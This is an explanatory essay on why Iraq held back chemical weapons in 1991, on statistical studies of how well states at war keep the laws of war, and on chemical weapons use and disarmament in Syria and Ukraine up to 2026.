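Iraq stopped making chemical agents in 1988 but restarted in April 1990. According to Charles Duelfer, the Special Advisor to the DCI, by that August it had deployed 1,000 nerve agent bombs and 50 warheads for its al-Husayn missile, which had a range of 650 kilometres. It also had thousands of chemical shells and short-range rockets. Many of the new weapons were Iraq's version of "binary" munitions, which held one ingredient of the nerve agent and needed crews to add the other from a jerrycan before use.

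Iraq also had biological weapons, which UN inspectors forced it to admit in 1995. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats to Deter Biological*, reports that a special missile unit held 25 warheads filled with anthrax, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin, as well as 50 chemical warheads.

Saddam Hussein told visiting American senators in April 1990 that his commanders had standing orders to fire whatever could reach Israel if an atomic bomb hit an Iraqi city and they received no instructions. The inspectors' evidence was consistent with a narrower arrangement, in which the special missile unit could fire if nuclear weapons destroyed Baghdad. They did not find that all commanders had the authority Saddam described.

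Saddam also recorded his meetings, and American forces captured the recordings in 2003. In a transcript published by Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group, Saddam asks whether the "germ and chemical warheads" have reached the people who would use them. Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, answers that chemical warheads are ready at air bases. According to a passage about Duelfer's report in the news digest Daily Alert, Saddam named targets for biological weapons in early January 1991. Israeli cities came first, especially Tel Aviv, followed by Riyadh and Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. American forces would become targets if they attacked with unconventional weapons.

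### Bush's letter and the decision behind it

President George H. W. Bush wrote a letter of warning to Saddam Hussein, dated 5 January 1991. Secretary of State James Baker took it to Geneva, where he met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, on 9 January. Aziz refused to accept the letter because he thought it disrespectful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout*. The White House published it three days later, and *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter to President Saddam* (1991) contains the full text.

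Bush wrote to Saddam that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons or the destruction of Kuwait's oilfields, and that he would hold Saddam directly responsible for terrorism against any member of the coalition. He warned that Saddam and his country would "pay a terrible price" for any of these acts.

Bush did not specify the punishment, mention nuclear weapons or suggest that any of the acts was worse than the others. He also warned in the letter that if Iraq stayed in Kuwait, it would "lose more than Kuwait", because Iraq's own future was at issue. This may have weakened the warning about gas. A threat deters only if the enemy can avoid the punishment by holding back, and Saddam could conclude that his rule was in danger whether or not he used gas.

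Baker told Aziz in Geneva that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against American forces, the United States would seek "the elimination of the current Iraqi regime" as well as the liberation of Kuwait. A secret directive that Bush signed on 15 January also made the use of such weapons a reason to seek Saddam's removal, according to the National Security Archive.

Bush had already decided against retaliating with nuclear or chemical weapons. He discussed the question with his advisers at Camp David on 24 December 1990 and ruled out a nuclear response even to a chemical or biological attack. Sagan compares their memoirs, which differ on how much the officials bluffed. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that they avoided even unspoken nuclear threats, but Baker wrote that he "deliberately left the impression" that a nuclear response was possible.

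Other officials found it hard to stay vague. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, proposed sending Iraq an explicit nuclear threat, but the administration refused. Lieutenant General Walter Boomer of the Marines told a reporter that the response to gas would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted he had made this up.

Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, and defence minister, Moshe Arens, also warned that an unconventional attack would cross a red line. On 2 February the US defence secretary, Richard Cheney, said on television that Israel might retaliate with unconventional weapons, and Arens replied that Saddam had reason to worry. *Nonconventional Deterrence between Three Parties*, by the Israeli researcher Avner Golov, uses captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam hardly distinguished between Israel and the United States. If so, an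 Israeli hint could have made an American nuclear attack seem more likely to him, although Bush had privately ruled one out.

### Fear of nuclear weapons and fear for the regime

Several senior Iraqis later said that fear of nuclear weapons had restrained Saddam. Wafic al-Samarrai, his head of military intelligence, said Saddam was convinced that the Americans would answer gas with nuclear weapons. Kamil gave the same explanation in 1995. That year, Aziz and other officials told the head of the UN inspectors that Bush's warning had been the deciding factor.

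Sagan thinks these statements are unreliable. By then the Iraqi government wanted sympathy, especially from other Arabs, and could gain some by presenting itself as the victim of nuclear threats. Telling Iraqi commanders that Saddam had saved the people from a nuclear attack also sounded better than saying he had feared for his own position. Neither motive fits Kamil well, since he had fled Iraq in August 1995, but as a defector he may have had other reasons to say what foreigners expected to hear.

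Evidence from before the war is harder to dismiss. In September 1990 Iraqi intelligence sent the country's leaders a study of American nuclear forces and policy. In December Baghdad held a large evacuation drill that simulated an attack with weapons of mass destruction by the United States or its allies. An analysis of captured records by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, concludes that such measures were more than routine planning and that Saddam really thought a nuclear attack was possible.

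Yet Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tests several explanations against the captured records and finds that American and Israeli deterrence played "only a minimal role" in protecting Israel from these weapons. This is hard to reconcile with his other study, which argues that Saddam feared a devastating nuclear attack and that Israel benefited from American nuclear power. Both findings may hold if Saddam's fear did not depend on the American and Israeli threats. By April 1990, nine months before Bush wrote to him, Saddam was already treating his chemical weapons as a means of responding to a nuclear attack. If he kept them in reserve for that purpose, using them first would have invited the attack they were meant to prevent, and Bush's letter may have added little.

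The threat to overthrow Saddam is a plausible alternative explanation, since he cared a great deal about staying in power. The Washington Institute gives it less weight because he believed that the United States had wanted to topple him since the late 1970s. April Glaspie, a former American ambassador to Iraq, said it was hard to persuade a man who thought his enemy "irredeemably hostile". But Saddam could believe that the United States wanted him gone and still doubt that it would send an army to Baghdad. A gas attack might have led it to do so, as Baker had warned.

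Duelfer judges that Saddam believed his chemical weapons, and the authority he had delegated to use them, helped keep the Americans from advancing on Baghdad. The coalition had other reasons to stop, including a UN mandate centred on Kuwait. Iraq and the United States could both finish the war believing that their own threats had worked.

### Obstacles on the battlefield

Iraq would have had trouble using gas in Kuwait even if Saddam had not feared the consequences. Its front-line soldiers had poor protective equipment, worse than the coalition's, so gas might have harmed them more than their enemies. The Federation of American Scientists lists this among the usual explanations, along with desert conditions that did not suit gas. It adds that the victorious coalition found no evidence that Iraq had moved chemical weapons into the Kuwait area.

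This last finding bears on wartime press stories, cited in *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997), that Saddam had let front-line commanders use gas once the ground offensive began. The stories were based on intercepted messages and intelligence sources, and a British signals officer said he had heard the release order. If the stories are true, fear of retaliation did not restrain Saddam on the battlefield, and his troops may have had no chemical weapons to fire. But he might also have kept the weapons away from the front to prevent commanders from acting on their own, as Germany did in the Second World War.

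Coalition air power made any late change of plan difficult. Aircraft wrecked much of Iraq's chemical industry, and lorries carrying shells to Kuwait would have had to travel under attack. Binary bombs also needed mixing at air bases that the coalition was bombing. Once the ground war began, Iraqi units had only a few days to obtain gas, choose targets and fire before they were retreating or surrendering.

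These obstacles do not explain why Iraq did not fire chemical warheads at Israeli and Saudi cities. Its missiles reached both countries, and chemical warheads there would not have endangered Iraqi troops. The Washington Institute also rejects technical difficulty as a full explanation, because Kamil told Saddam in January 1991 that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready. Kamil may have exaggerated to please him, and the warheads might not have spread their contents well. But Saddam apparently believed he could use them, so the case that fear of retaliation deterred him is stronger for the missile attacks than for the fighting in Kuwait.

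### The burning oilfields

Iraqi special forces set fire to Kuwait's oilfields before they withdrew, and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets. Bush had warned him in a letter that the United States would not tolerate either of these acts or the use of chemical weapons. Sagan uses this to challenge the claim that the letter deterred Saddam from using chemical weapons. Bush had made the same threat about all three acts, so the threat cannot by itself explain why Saddam avoided only one of them.

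A defender of deterrence can reply that Saddam did not expect the same punishment for each act. In Geneva, Baker had linked the fall of the regime specifically to chemical and biological weapons. A nuclear response to oil fires would also have been much less credible than one to a gas attack that killed thousands of people. Saddam might have been able to deny responsibility for terrorism.

This reply is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with the simple account that Bush forbade three acts and Saddam complied. It depends instead on Baker's spoken warning and on Saddam's own estimate of what each act would provoke. By covering all three acts with one threat, Bush may even have made his warning about gas less convincing, since he was unlikely to overthrow a government over burning oil wells, and he did end the war with Saddam still in power.

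### Sarin against the rebels

Within days of the ceasefire, Shia Muslims across southern Iraq rebelled, and the government lost control of the city of Karbala. Kamil ordered chemical weapons for use against the rebels. He asked for VX, a very persistent nerve agent, but none was available. His staff then rejected mustard gas because outsiders could detect it too easily, and chose sarin instead.

The Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991* draws on interviews that Duelfer's team held with people from the weapons programme. It says that technicians mixed sarin in R-400 bombs at Tamuz air base on 7 March. Helicopters then dropped between 10 and 20 of the bombs near Karbala, or as many as 32 by another account. Each bomb could hold about 90 litres, so 32 bombs could have carried about 2,900 litres.

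The attack seems to have failed. The R-400 bomb was meant for fast, low-flying jets, but the ceasefire terms barred Iraq from flying anything except helicopters. The bombs probably did not work properly when a slow helicopter released them. After an angry call from their superiors, technicians filled larger bombs with tear gas, and helicopters dropped up to 200 of these around Karbala and Najaf. Nobody knows how many people the sarin killed or injured. Refugees, American soldiers and intelligence sources had reported chemical attacks at the time, according to a Department of Defense inquiry, but outside investigators did not confirm the use of sarin until 2004.

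Saddam's government had therefore not given up gas on principle. When rebels threatened its survival, it was willing to risk sending the helicopters while coalition troops were still inside Iraq. Its choice of a less detectable gas suggests that officials still worried about how the Americans would respond. Bush had warned Iraq in his letter against any use of chemical weapons, but Baker had threatened to remove the regime only if Iraq used them against American forces. The United States did not intervene to protect the rebels.

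### The commitment trap

Baker called the American policy of 1991 "calculated ambiguity", and he and many others believed it had worked. Later administrations kept the policy. In 1996 Defence Secretary William Perry promised an "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating" response to chemical attack without saying whether it would be nuclear.

Sagan argues that this policy creates a commitment trap, in which a leader who hints at nuclear retaliation may later feel bound to carry it out. An enemy judges a threat partly by the interests at stake, the risk of counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation and the legitimacy of the response. A new threat barely changes these factors, but it makes inaction more damaging to the leader's reputation. The threat becomes more believable only for that reason, so a president cannot gain extra deterrence without also increasing the pressure to use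 nuclear weapons if deterrence fails.

A nuclear threat can make a chemical attack less likely but nuclear use more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without a threat the chance of a chemical attack is 10 per cent, and the chance that the president answers it with nuclear weapons is 2 per cent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent. If a threat halves the chance of attack to 5 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear reply to 30 per cent, the overall chance of nuclear use rises to 1.5 per cent, more than seven times as high. The threat reduces both dangers only if it cuts the chance of attack by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a nuclear reply.

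Sagan's main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In September, President John F. Kennedy warned against Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba. After American intelligence discovered missiles there in October, he felt that even this vague warning committed him. He told his advisers that he should have said "we don't care", but that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks.

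Bush did not remove Saddam over the oilfields or terrorism, which is a counterexample to the trap of feeling bound to carry out one's threats. He could avoid the trap more easily than Kennedy because he was already bombing Iraq, could treat its defeat as the "terrible price", and had kept his nuclear hints very vague. Sagan doubts that later presidents could do the same, because the memoirs revealed that Bush had been bluffing and his successors might need blunter threats to be believed. Officials had already gone further than the policy allowed. In 1998 General Eugene Habiger, head of US Strategic Command, told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" in response to rogue states' weapons of mass destruction.

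Nuclear threats can also make an accident more likely. A leader who fears a nuclear attack on his capital has reason to let officers fire without his order, as Saddam apparently did. On 28 January 1991 American bombs blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it was nuclear. Ten days later a British commando who saw a very large conventional bomb explode reportedly announced over an open radio that his side had "just nuked Kuwait". An Iraqi missile officer who had lost contact with Baghdad could have made the same mistake.

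Sagan would replace the ambiguity with a clear promise of devastating conventional retaliation, backed where suitable by threats to overthrow the regime or try its leaders. He accepts that this would give up some deterrence, but expects the loss to be small in the worst case, a biological attack that killed thousands in a city, because an enemy planning one would fear a nuclear response whatever American officials had said.

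## What comparisons across a century of wars show

Historians can explain why Iraq held back its gas in January 1991 and used sarin in March, but no one can tell from a single case how often treaties restrain states at war. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing every war between states since about 1900. James Morrow finds that treaties help when both enemies have ratified them. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) finds that treaties did not reduce the killing of civilians. Geoffrey Wallace finds that treaties did little for prisoners and political systems and war aims mattered more.

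### How Morrow scored compliance

Morrow and his assistants covered the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in China in 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of enemies and scored each side separately, so Germany's treatment of French prisoners in the First World War is one case and France's treatment of German prisoners is another. Eleven Allied states and four Central Powers make 44 possible pairs for that war. The team dropped pairs that never fought, such as the United States and Bulgaria, and merged states that fought under one command.

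They scored nine issues: gas and germ weapons, bombing, conduct at sea, armistices, prisoners, the wounded, civilians, cultural property and declarations of war. For each case they judged how serious and how frequent the violations were, and Morrow combined the two judgements into four levels. A state complied fully if the sources reported no violations. Its compliance was high if it committed only minor violations or infrequent major ones, and low if major violations were frequent. The lowest level, noncompliance, meant so many major violations that the state was ignoring the rule.

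In draft chapters published by IILJ, which became a book in 2014, Morrow reports 947 cases with usable evidence, excluding declarations of war. States complied fully in 41 per cent of cases, while compliance was high in 32 per cent, low in 21 per cent and absent in 6 per cent. He measured conduct against the most recent treaty text, even if the state had not accepted it, which let him compare states that had ratified a rule with states that had not. For bombing, he used a 1938 draft that no state signed.

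### Which rules held

The table gives the draft's results for each issue. The combined score adds both enemies' compliance levels and runs from 2, when both comply fully, to 8, when neither complies at all.

| Issue | Who can break the rule | Pairs of enemies | Pairs with any violation | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and germ weapons | High command | 102 | 23% | 2.5 |
| Armistices | Local commanders | 34 | 62% | 3.3 |
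| Bombing | Pilots | 80 | 75% | 3.4 |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains | 50 | 76% | 3.6 |
| Cultural property | Any soldier | 33 | 97% | 4.2 |
| The wounded | Any soldier | 59 | 97% | 4.2 |
| Prisoners | Any soldier | 85 | 93% | 4.6 |
| Civilians | Any soldier | 90 | 98% | 5.1 |

This order fits Morrow's argument that stray acts by soldiers wear down the expectation of restraint. Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* gives two examples from the Second World War. An American medic on the river Roer showed his red cross, and soldiers on both sides shouted that they would hold their fire while he fetched a wounded man in a wheelbarrow. One German kept shooting, but the truce survived. On the Pacific island of Peleliu, the medical orderly Robert Thobaben carried a carbine and wore no red cross on his helmet because he thought the Japanese would aim at it.

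Part of the contrast in the table comes from Morrow's method. When he had no evidence about one side, he assumed that it had committed some violations against civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property, but none at sea or with gas. The limited military value of gas may also help explain the ban's good record. The worst conduct was usually official policy. When soldiers broke a rule against their government's wishes, the state's compliance fell to the lowest level in 1 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent when the violations were policy. Undisciplined soldiers can therefore explain why almost every army harmed some prisoners, but not why a few governments let prisoners die in huge numbers.

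### Ratification and reciprocity

States complied fully in 42 per cent of cases when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, and in 39 per cent of the others. The average combined scores in the draft show why this small gap is a misleading measure of ratification's effect. Lower scores are better, and the number of pairs is in brackets.

| Rules | Neither side ratified | Both sides ratified |
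|---|---|---|
| Gas, armistices, bombing, conduct at sea | 3.21 (119) | 2.84 (104) |
| Cultural property, the wounded, prisoners, civilians | 5.09 (47) | 4.40 (157) |
| All eight issues | 3.74 (166) | 3.78 (261) |

Enemies behaved better on each group of rules when both had ratified than when neither had, but the difference disappears when the groups are combined. This is because 60 per cent of the pairs in which both sides had ratified involve the rules that are hardest to keep, compared with 28 per cent of the pairs in which neither had. Pairs in which only one side had ratified did worst, with an average of 4.23.

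Enemies also tended to behave alike. Both sides were at the same level of compliance in 54 per cent of pairs, and more than one level apart in only 7 per cent. If their conduct had been unrelated, about 33 per cent would have matched. Some of the excess arises because most states avoid gas and most harm civilians whatever the enemy does, rather than from reciprocity. Morrow therefore uses a statistical model that holds the issue and several other factors constant and accounts for the influence of each side's conduct on the other's.

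In Morrow's model, joint ratification strengthens reciprocity, measured as how much worse a state behaves when its enemy's compliance falls from high to none. This decline is about 26 per cent larger for democracies, and 43 per cent larger for other states, when both sides have ratified than when neither has. It is more than twice as large as when only the responding state has ratified. Joint ratification also makes full compliance modestly more likely.

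Ratification by itself is associated with better conduct only among democracies, a result Morrow also reported in the *American Political Science Review* in 2007. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group in the draft, including non-democracies. About a third of their poor record comes from bombing, which no treaty in force covered and which democracies carried out on a large scale. Non-democracies that had made reservations committed more violations than those that had not, but this pattern did not hold among democracies.

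In the model, a state's expected compliance is about one level lower for rules protecting civilians than for rules on gas. It is also about one level lower when the enemy does not comply at all than when the enemy complies fully, if both states have ratified the treaty. These are the two largest effects. Ratification by a democracy has the next largest, and relative power matters little.

Retaliation usually stays within one issue. Morrow tested 28 combinations of issues to see whether unusually bad conduct by one side on one issue went with unusually bad conduct by its enemy on another. He found five statistically significant links, where chance would produce about three, and two of the five ran in the opposite direction. Italy's claim that it could use gas in response to the torture of prisoners was therefore not typical of how states behave.

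### When violations begin

The risk that a state will break a rule for the first time is highest at the start of a war. Morrow estimates that the daily risk falls by more than a third in the first ten days and by more than half within a month. After a year it is about an eighth of its initial level. The cumulative chance of a violation is about 15 per cent after one month and more than 40 per cent after a year.

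This is consistent with his argument that a government which sees an advantage in breaking a rule will do so at once. But the risk would also fall if some rules were more fragile than others. Suppose half of all rules have a 50 per cent chance of failing each month and the rest have a 2 per cent chance. Each rule's own risk stays the same, but the average risk falls from 26 per cent in the first month to under 4 per cent in the sixth because most of the fragile rules have already failed.

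Once one side has broken a rule, the other has an estimated chance of about five in six of breaking it within five days. Morrow acknowledges that this timing does not prove retaliation. Two armies that meet in battle may both start killing prisoners in the same week without either copying the other. A state that lacks the weapon its enemy used takes longer to reply, as Britain did in 1915.

Morrow's model also predicted that when a first violation comes late, the winning side will commit it. He found nine serious first violations that came at least a year into a war. The violator wasn't clearly winning in any of them, and was clearly losing in only one, when Serbia marched Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains in 1915. In five of the nine, neither side had the upper hand. These cases support neither his prediction nor the common belief that desperate losers break the rules.

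He also looked at 17 serious violations that came much earlier than his statistics predicted. In 11 of them, including Japan's use of gas in China, he judged that the violator would have gained even if the victim had retaliated.

### Civilians and prisoners

*Covenants Without the Sword* covers the wars between states from 1900 to 2003. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed no fewer civilians than other states, even when they were democracies or both sides had signed. Ethnic and religious differences did not explain the killing either. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition and campaigns against guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims. The paper argues that governments kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or reduce the enemy's war production.

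In *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?*, Wallace (2012) examined the treatment of prisoners in 79 wars from 1898 to 2003. He left out states that captured nobody or had no control over their prisoner policy. He rated each captor's abuse as low, medium or high, based on the worst of six kinds of violation, including execution, torture and starvation.

In Wallace's model, an average captor has a 31 per cent chance of committing high levels of abuse against prisoners. Democracies were less than half as likely as other states to do this. The chance roughly doubled in wars of attrition and tripled when the captor wanted to annex territory. It also more than doubled when the enemy's abuse rose from medium to high. Ratification by both sides reduced abuse, but the effect was only weakly significant statistically. Ratification by the captor alone had no clear effect. In *Life and Death in Captivity*,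 Wallace (2015) again explained abuse mainly by the captor's political system and the nature of the war.

### Where the findings conflict

| | Morrow | *Covenants Without the Sword* | Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Level of compliance on eight issues | Intentional killing of civilians | Official abuse of prisoners |
| Wars | 1900–1991 | 1900–2003 | 1898–2003 |
| Joint ratification | Stronger reciprocity, somewhat better conduct | No effect | Weak evidence of less abuse |
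| Democracy | Better conduct if it has ratified | No effect | Less abuse |

These results conflict less than they appear to. Only 90 of Morrow's 533 pairs concern civilians, so treaties could improve his averages by helping prisoners and the wounded, even without saving civilians. His scale also counts torture and unlawful detention. An army might stop such abuses after its government ratifies a treaty but still follow orders to starve a city.

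Wallace suggests two reasons why democracies may spare prisoners but not civilians. Democracies tend to fight abroad, where an enemy can capture their soldiers but cannot easily reach their civilians at home. Their leaders may also expect to gain more militarily by attacking civilians than by abusing prisoners.

The studies disagree more sharply about causes. Morrow emphasises law and reciprocity, whereas the other two emphasise what a government wants from the war. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, uses Germany's treatment of prisoners as the clearest illustration of the book's argument, because Germany and the Western Allies had ratified the prisoner treaty and the Soviet Union had not. But Germany also wanted to annex Soviet territory, and Wallace's model predicts severe abuse in such wars whatever the law. A comparison that left out war aims would attribute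 the whole difference between the treatment of Western and Soviet prisoners to the treaty.

### Problems of inference

States often ratify treaties that they already intend to keep, so those that ratify would behave better even if the treaty changed nobody's mind. Morrow accepts much of this, since in his theory ratification works partly by screening out states that will not respect limits. The finding that states retaliated more strongly when both sides had ratified gives his theory some support, because a state that was humane only by habit would have no reason to do so. But his data cannot show how the same governments would have fought without a treaty.

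Another problem is that Morrow counted states without gas as complying with the ban, on the assumption that they could have made it. For bombing, he left out states without air forces. Of the 102 pairs he scored for gas, 79 had no violation. Leaving out 40 of those 79 as unable to use gas would raise the share of pairs with a violation from 23 to 37 per cent. About 65 would have to be left out before gas had as high a share of violations as armistices, the issue with the next best record. The gas ban's first place is therefore fairly secure, but its compliance rate is probably overstated.

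The cases are not independent either. Germany's decision not to use gas in the Second World War appears once for each of its main enemies. If *m* cases from one war have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) separate cases. For example, 20 cases with an average correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information as three separate cases. Morrow reduces the problem by merging states under one command, and Wallace adjusts his margins of error for cases from the same war, but the two world wars still strongly influence any such comparison.

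All these scores also depend on judgement. Wallace's coders agreed on about 70 per cent of their decisions, and armies try to hide their atrocities. Morrow found similar patterns with and without the cases for which he had assumed one side's conduct.

Chilton, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds it hard to follow how Morrow tests each hypothesis, and notes that Morrow's emphasis on democracy does not come from his theory. He also doubts that the results will apply to future wars. Most recent wars have been civil wars, which Morrow does not cover. Almost every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so membership no longer shows which governments intend to comply. If Morrow is right, Chilton says, pressing reluctant governments to ratify new treaties would be a mistake, because an enemy could learn less from their signatures.

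## Weapons bans during the wars in Syria and Ukraine, 2012–2026

Morrow's data end in 1991, before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Syria's government later broke the convention repeatedly, and there is strong evidence that Russia has broken it in Ukraine. Russia's invasion led several neighbouring states to leave the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, while the war continued.

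### What the convention added

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes beyond the older ban on use by requiring each party to declare and destroy its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supervises the destruction and inspects civilian plants that handle chemicals useful for weapons. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, or nearly two-thirds of the amount that armies used in the First World War.

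The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. A state may own chlorine to purify water but may not drop it on people. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it "as a method of warfare", which rules out the argument Japanese officers made after 1945 that tear gas was lawful in war. Because the convention allows these other uses, every government can still lawfully keep chemicals that it could misuse.

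Inspectors mostly check what a state has declared. A party that suspects another of hiding weapons can demand a challenge inspection at any site, but in the convention's first 25 years no party did so. Demanding one is a serious accusation, and the accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

### Syria joins under threat

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its civil war began. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from about 300 to more than 1,400. UN inspectors confirmed that sarin was used, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad, which denied responsibility.

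President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", so he faced the commitment trap that Sagan describes. He prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part and Congress seemed likely to refuse approval. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention in September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014.

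Syria had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968, but it gave up most of its chemical weapons only under the threat of force, while its government was fighting a war for survival. It had little choice, because American air strikes might have helped the rebels win, while its conventional weapons and its allies could still keep it in power.

### Chlorine, sarin and the Russian veto

Government helicopters were dropping chlorine on rebel areas by the spring of 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left Syria. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. It blamed the government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks.

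Russia, Assad's ally, rejected the finding on Khan Shaykhun and called the investigation biased. In October and November 2017 it vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation, which then ended. The following June, the OPCW's members voted over Russian objections to let the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria. Its new team blamed the Syrian air force for several more attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people at Douma in April 2018. Ukraine (2026) welcomed the team's fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita, in a statement to the OPCW.

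The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and joined Britain and France in further strikes after the one on Douma. These strikes harmed Assad much less than the campaign he had feared in 2013 would have. Chlorine attacks had brought no military response for years, so he could reasonably conclude that small attacks with a common industrial chemical were fairly safe. That does not explain why he also used sarin, which was easier to identify and more likely to provoke a response.

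### What Syria had hidden

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised to destroy any remaining chemical weapons. Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons sites in 2013, but the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites.

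Karabacak and Demir (2026) reported in *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* that the Syrian authorities had counted 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 munitions similar to the rockets used at Ghouta. The authorities also found ingredients for sarin and detained 18 people. The new government has an interest in discrediting Assad, but OPCW inspectors verified the items before they were stored. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, said the finds confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information, according to AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*.

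By September 2026 Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November, however, the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, Deutsch reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). In the Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, an expert estimates that the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution by October. The unpaid €13.6 million would account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW planned to pause its operations in December, including deployments to Syria.

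The inspectors had removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal but could not prove they had removed all of it. Even a small hidden stock was enough for attacks like Khan Shaykhun. A larger one would have let Assad use sarin more often, so the incomplete disarmament probably still saved lives.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine, both parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, have accused each other of using chemical weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a lung-damaging chemical that armies used in the First World War. Days later, the OPCW said that both sides' accusations were "insufficiently substantiated" and that neither country had formally requested an investigation, according to News24 (2024).

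Ukraine then asked the OPCW for technical help. The first report (OPCW, 2024) concerns an incident on 20 September 2024 at a trench near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukrainian border guards heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. The soldier who went to look found a grenade, smelled something pungent and had watering eyes for about five minutes. Two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it.

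In February 2025 the OPCW reported finding CS in samples from three more incidents. Its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), published in June, describes a drone that Ukrainian guards shot down near Mariivka. The guards found two grenades with the wreckage, and laboratories again detected CS.

Ukrainian investigators, not OPCW inspectors, had collected these samples at the front. The inspectors therefore interviewed witnesses, checked when and where the Ukrainians had filmed their work, and concluded that the samples had stayed under proper control. They identified the chemical but did not say who had used it. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* attributed a finding about Russia to the OPCW that the first report did not contain.

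In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of chemicals had become widespread and included chloropicrin. The Dutch defence minister linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to this use of chemicals. The services published their conclusions but not their samples, and the three OPCW reports confirm only CS.

### How much gas, and what for

By November 2026 Ukraine claimed to have recorded 14,000 incidents, including 3,000 in which troops needed medical attention, according to *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026). Ukraine had counted 4,600 from February 2023 to October 2024 and more than 12,500 by early 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. These totals imply about 230 incidents a month in the first period, roughly 460 a month until March 2026 and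 fewer than 200 a month after that. The trend is uncertain because it may partly reflect changes in reporting.

Ukraine also often cannot tell which chemical its soldiers have encountered. A Ukrainian colonel told The Kyiv Independent that the agent was identified in only 15 of 323 cases in one month of 2024 (*UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*). Detectors that could identify more of the agents cost between $100,000 and $600,000 each.

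Russian drones reportedly drop gas grenades into dugouts to force soldiers into the open, where other drones or artillery can kill them. Japanese troops in China used irritants in much the same way.

### Blame and denial in late 2026

Ukrainian investigators blamed Russian forces for the Illinka attack in findings that the OPCW's members received on 17 November 2026. The investigators' evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. They also traced the type of grenade from a Russian state factory through a military arsenal to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. The OPCW judged the investigators' procedures sound but did not itself say who was responsible.

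Two days later, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect. They accuse him of ordering attacks with at least seven gas grenades, according to *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks* (2026), from the newsletter Meanwhile in Ukraine. No court has tested the accusation. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the use of OPCW mechanisms to identify those responsible.

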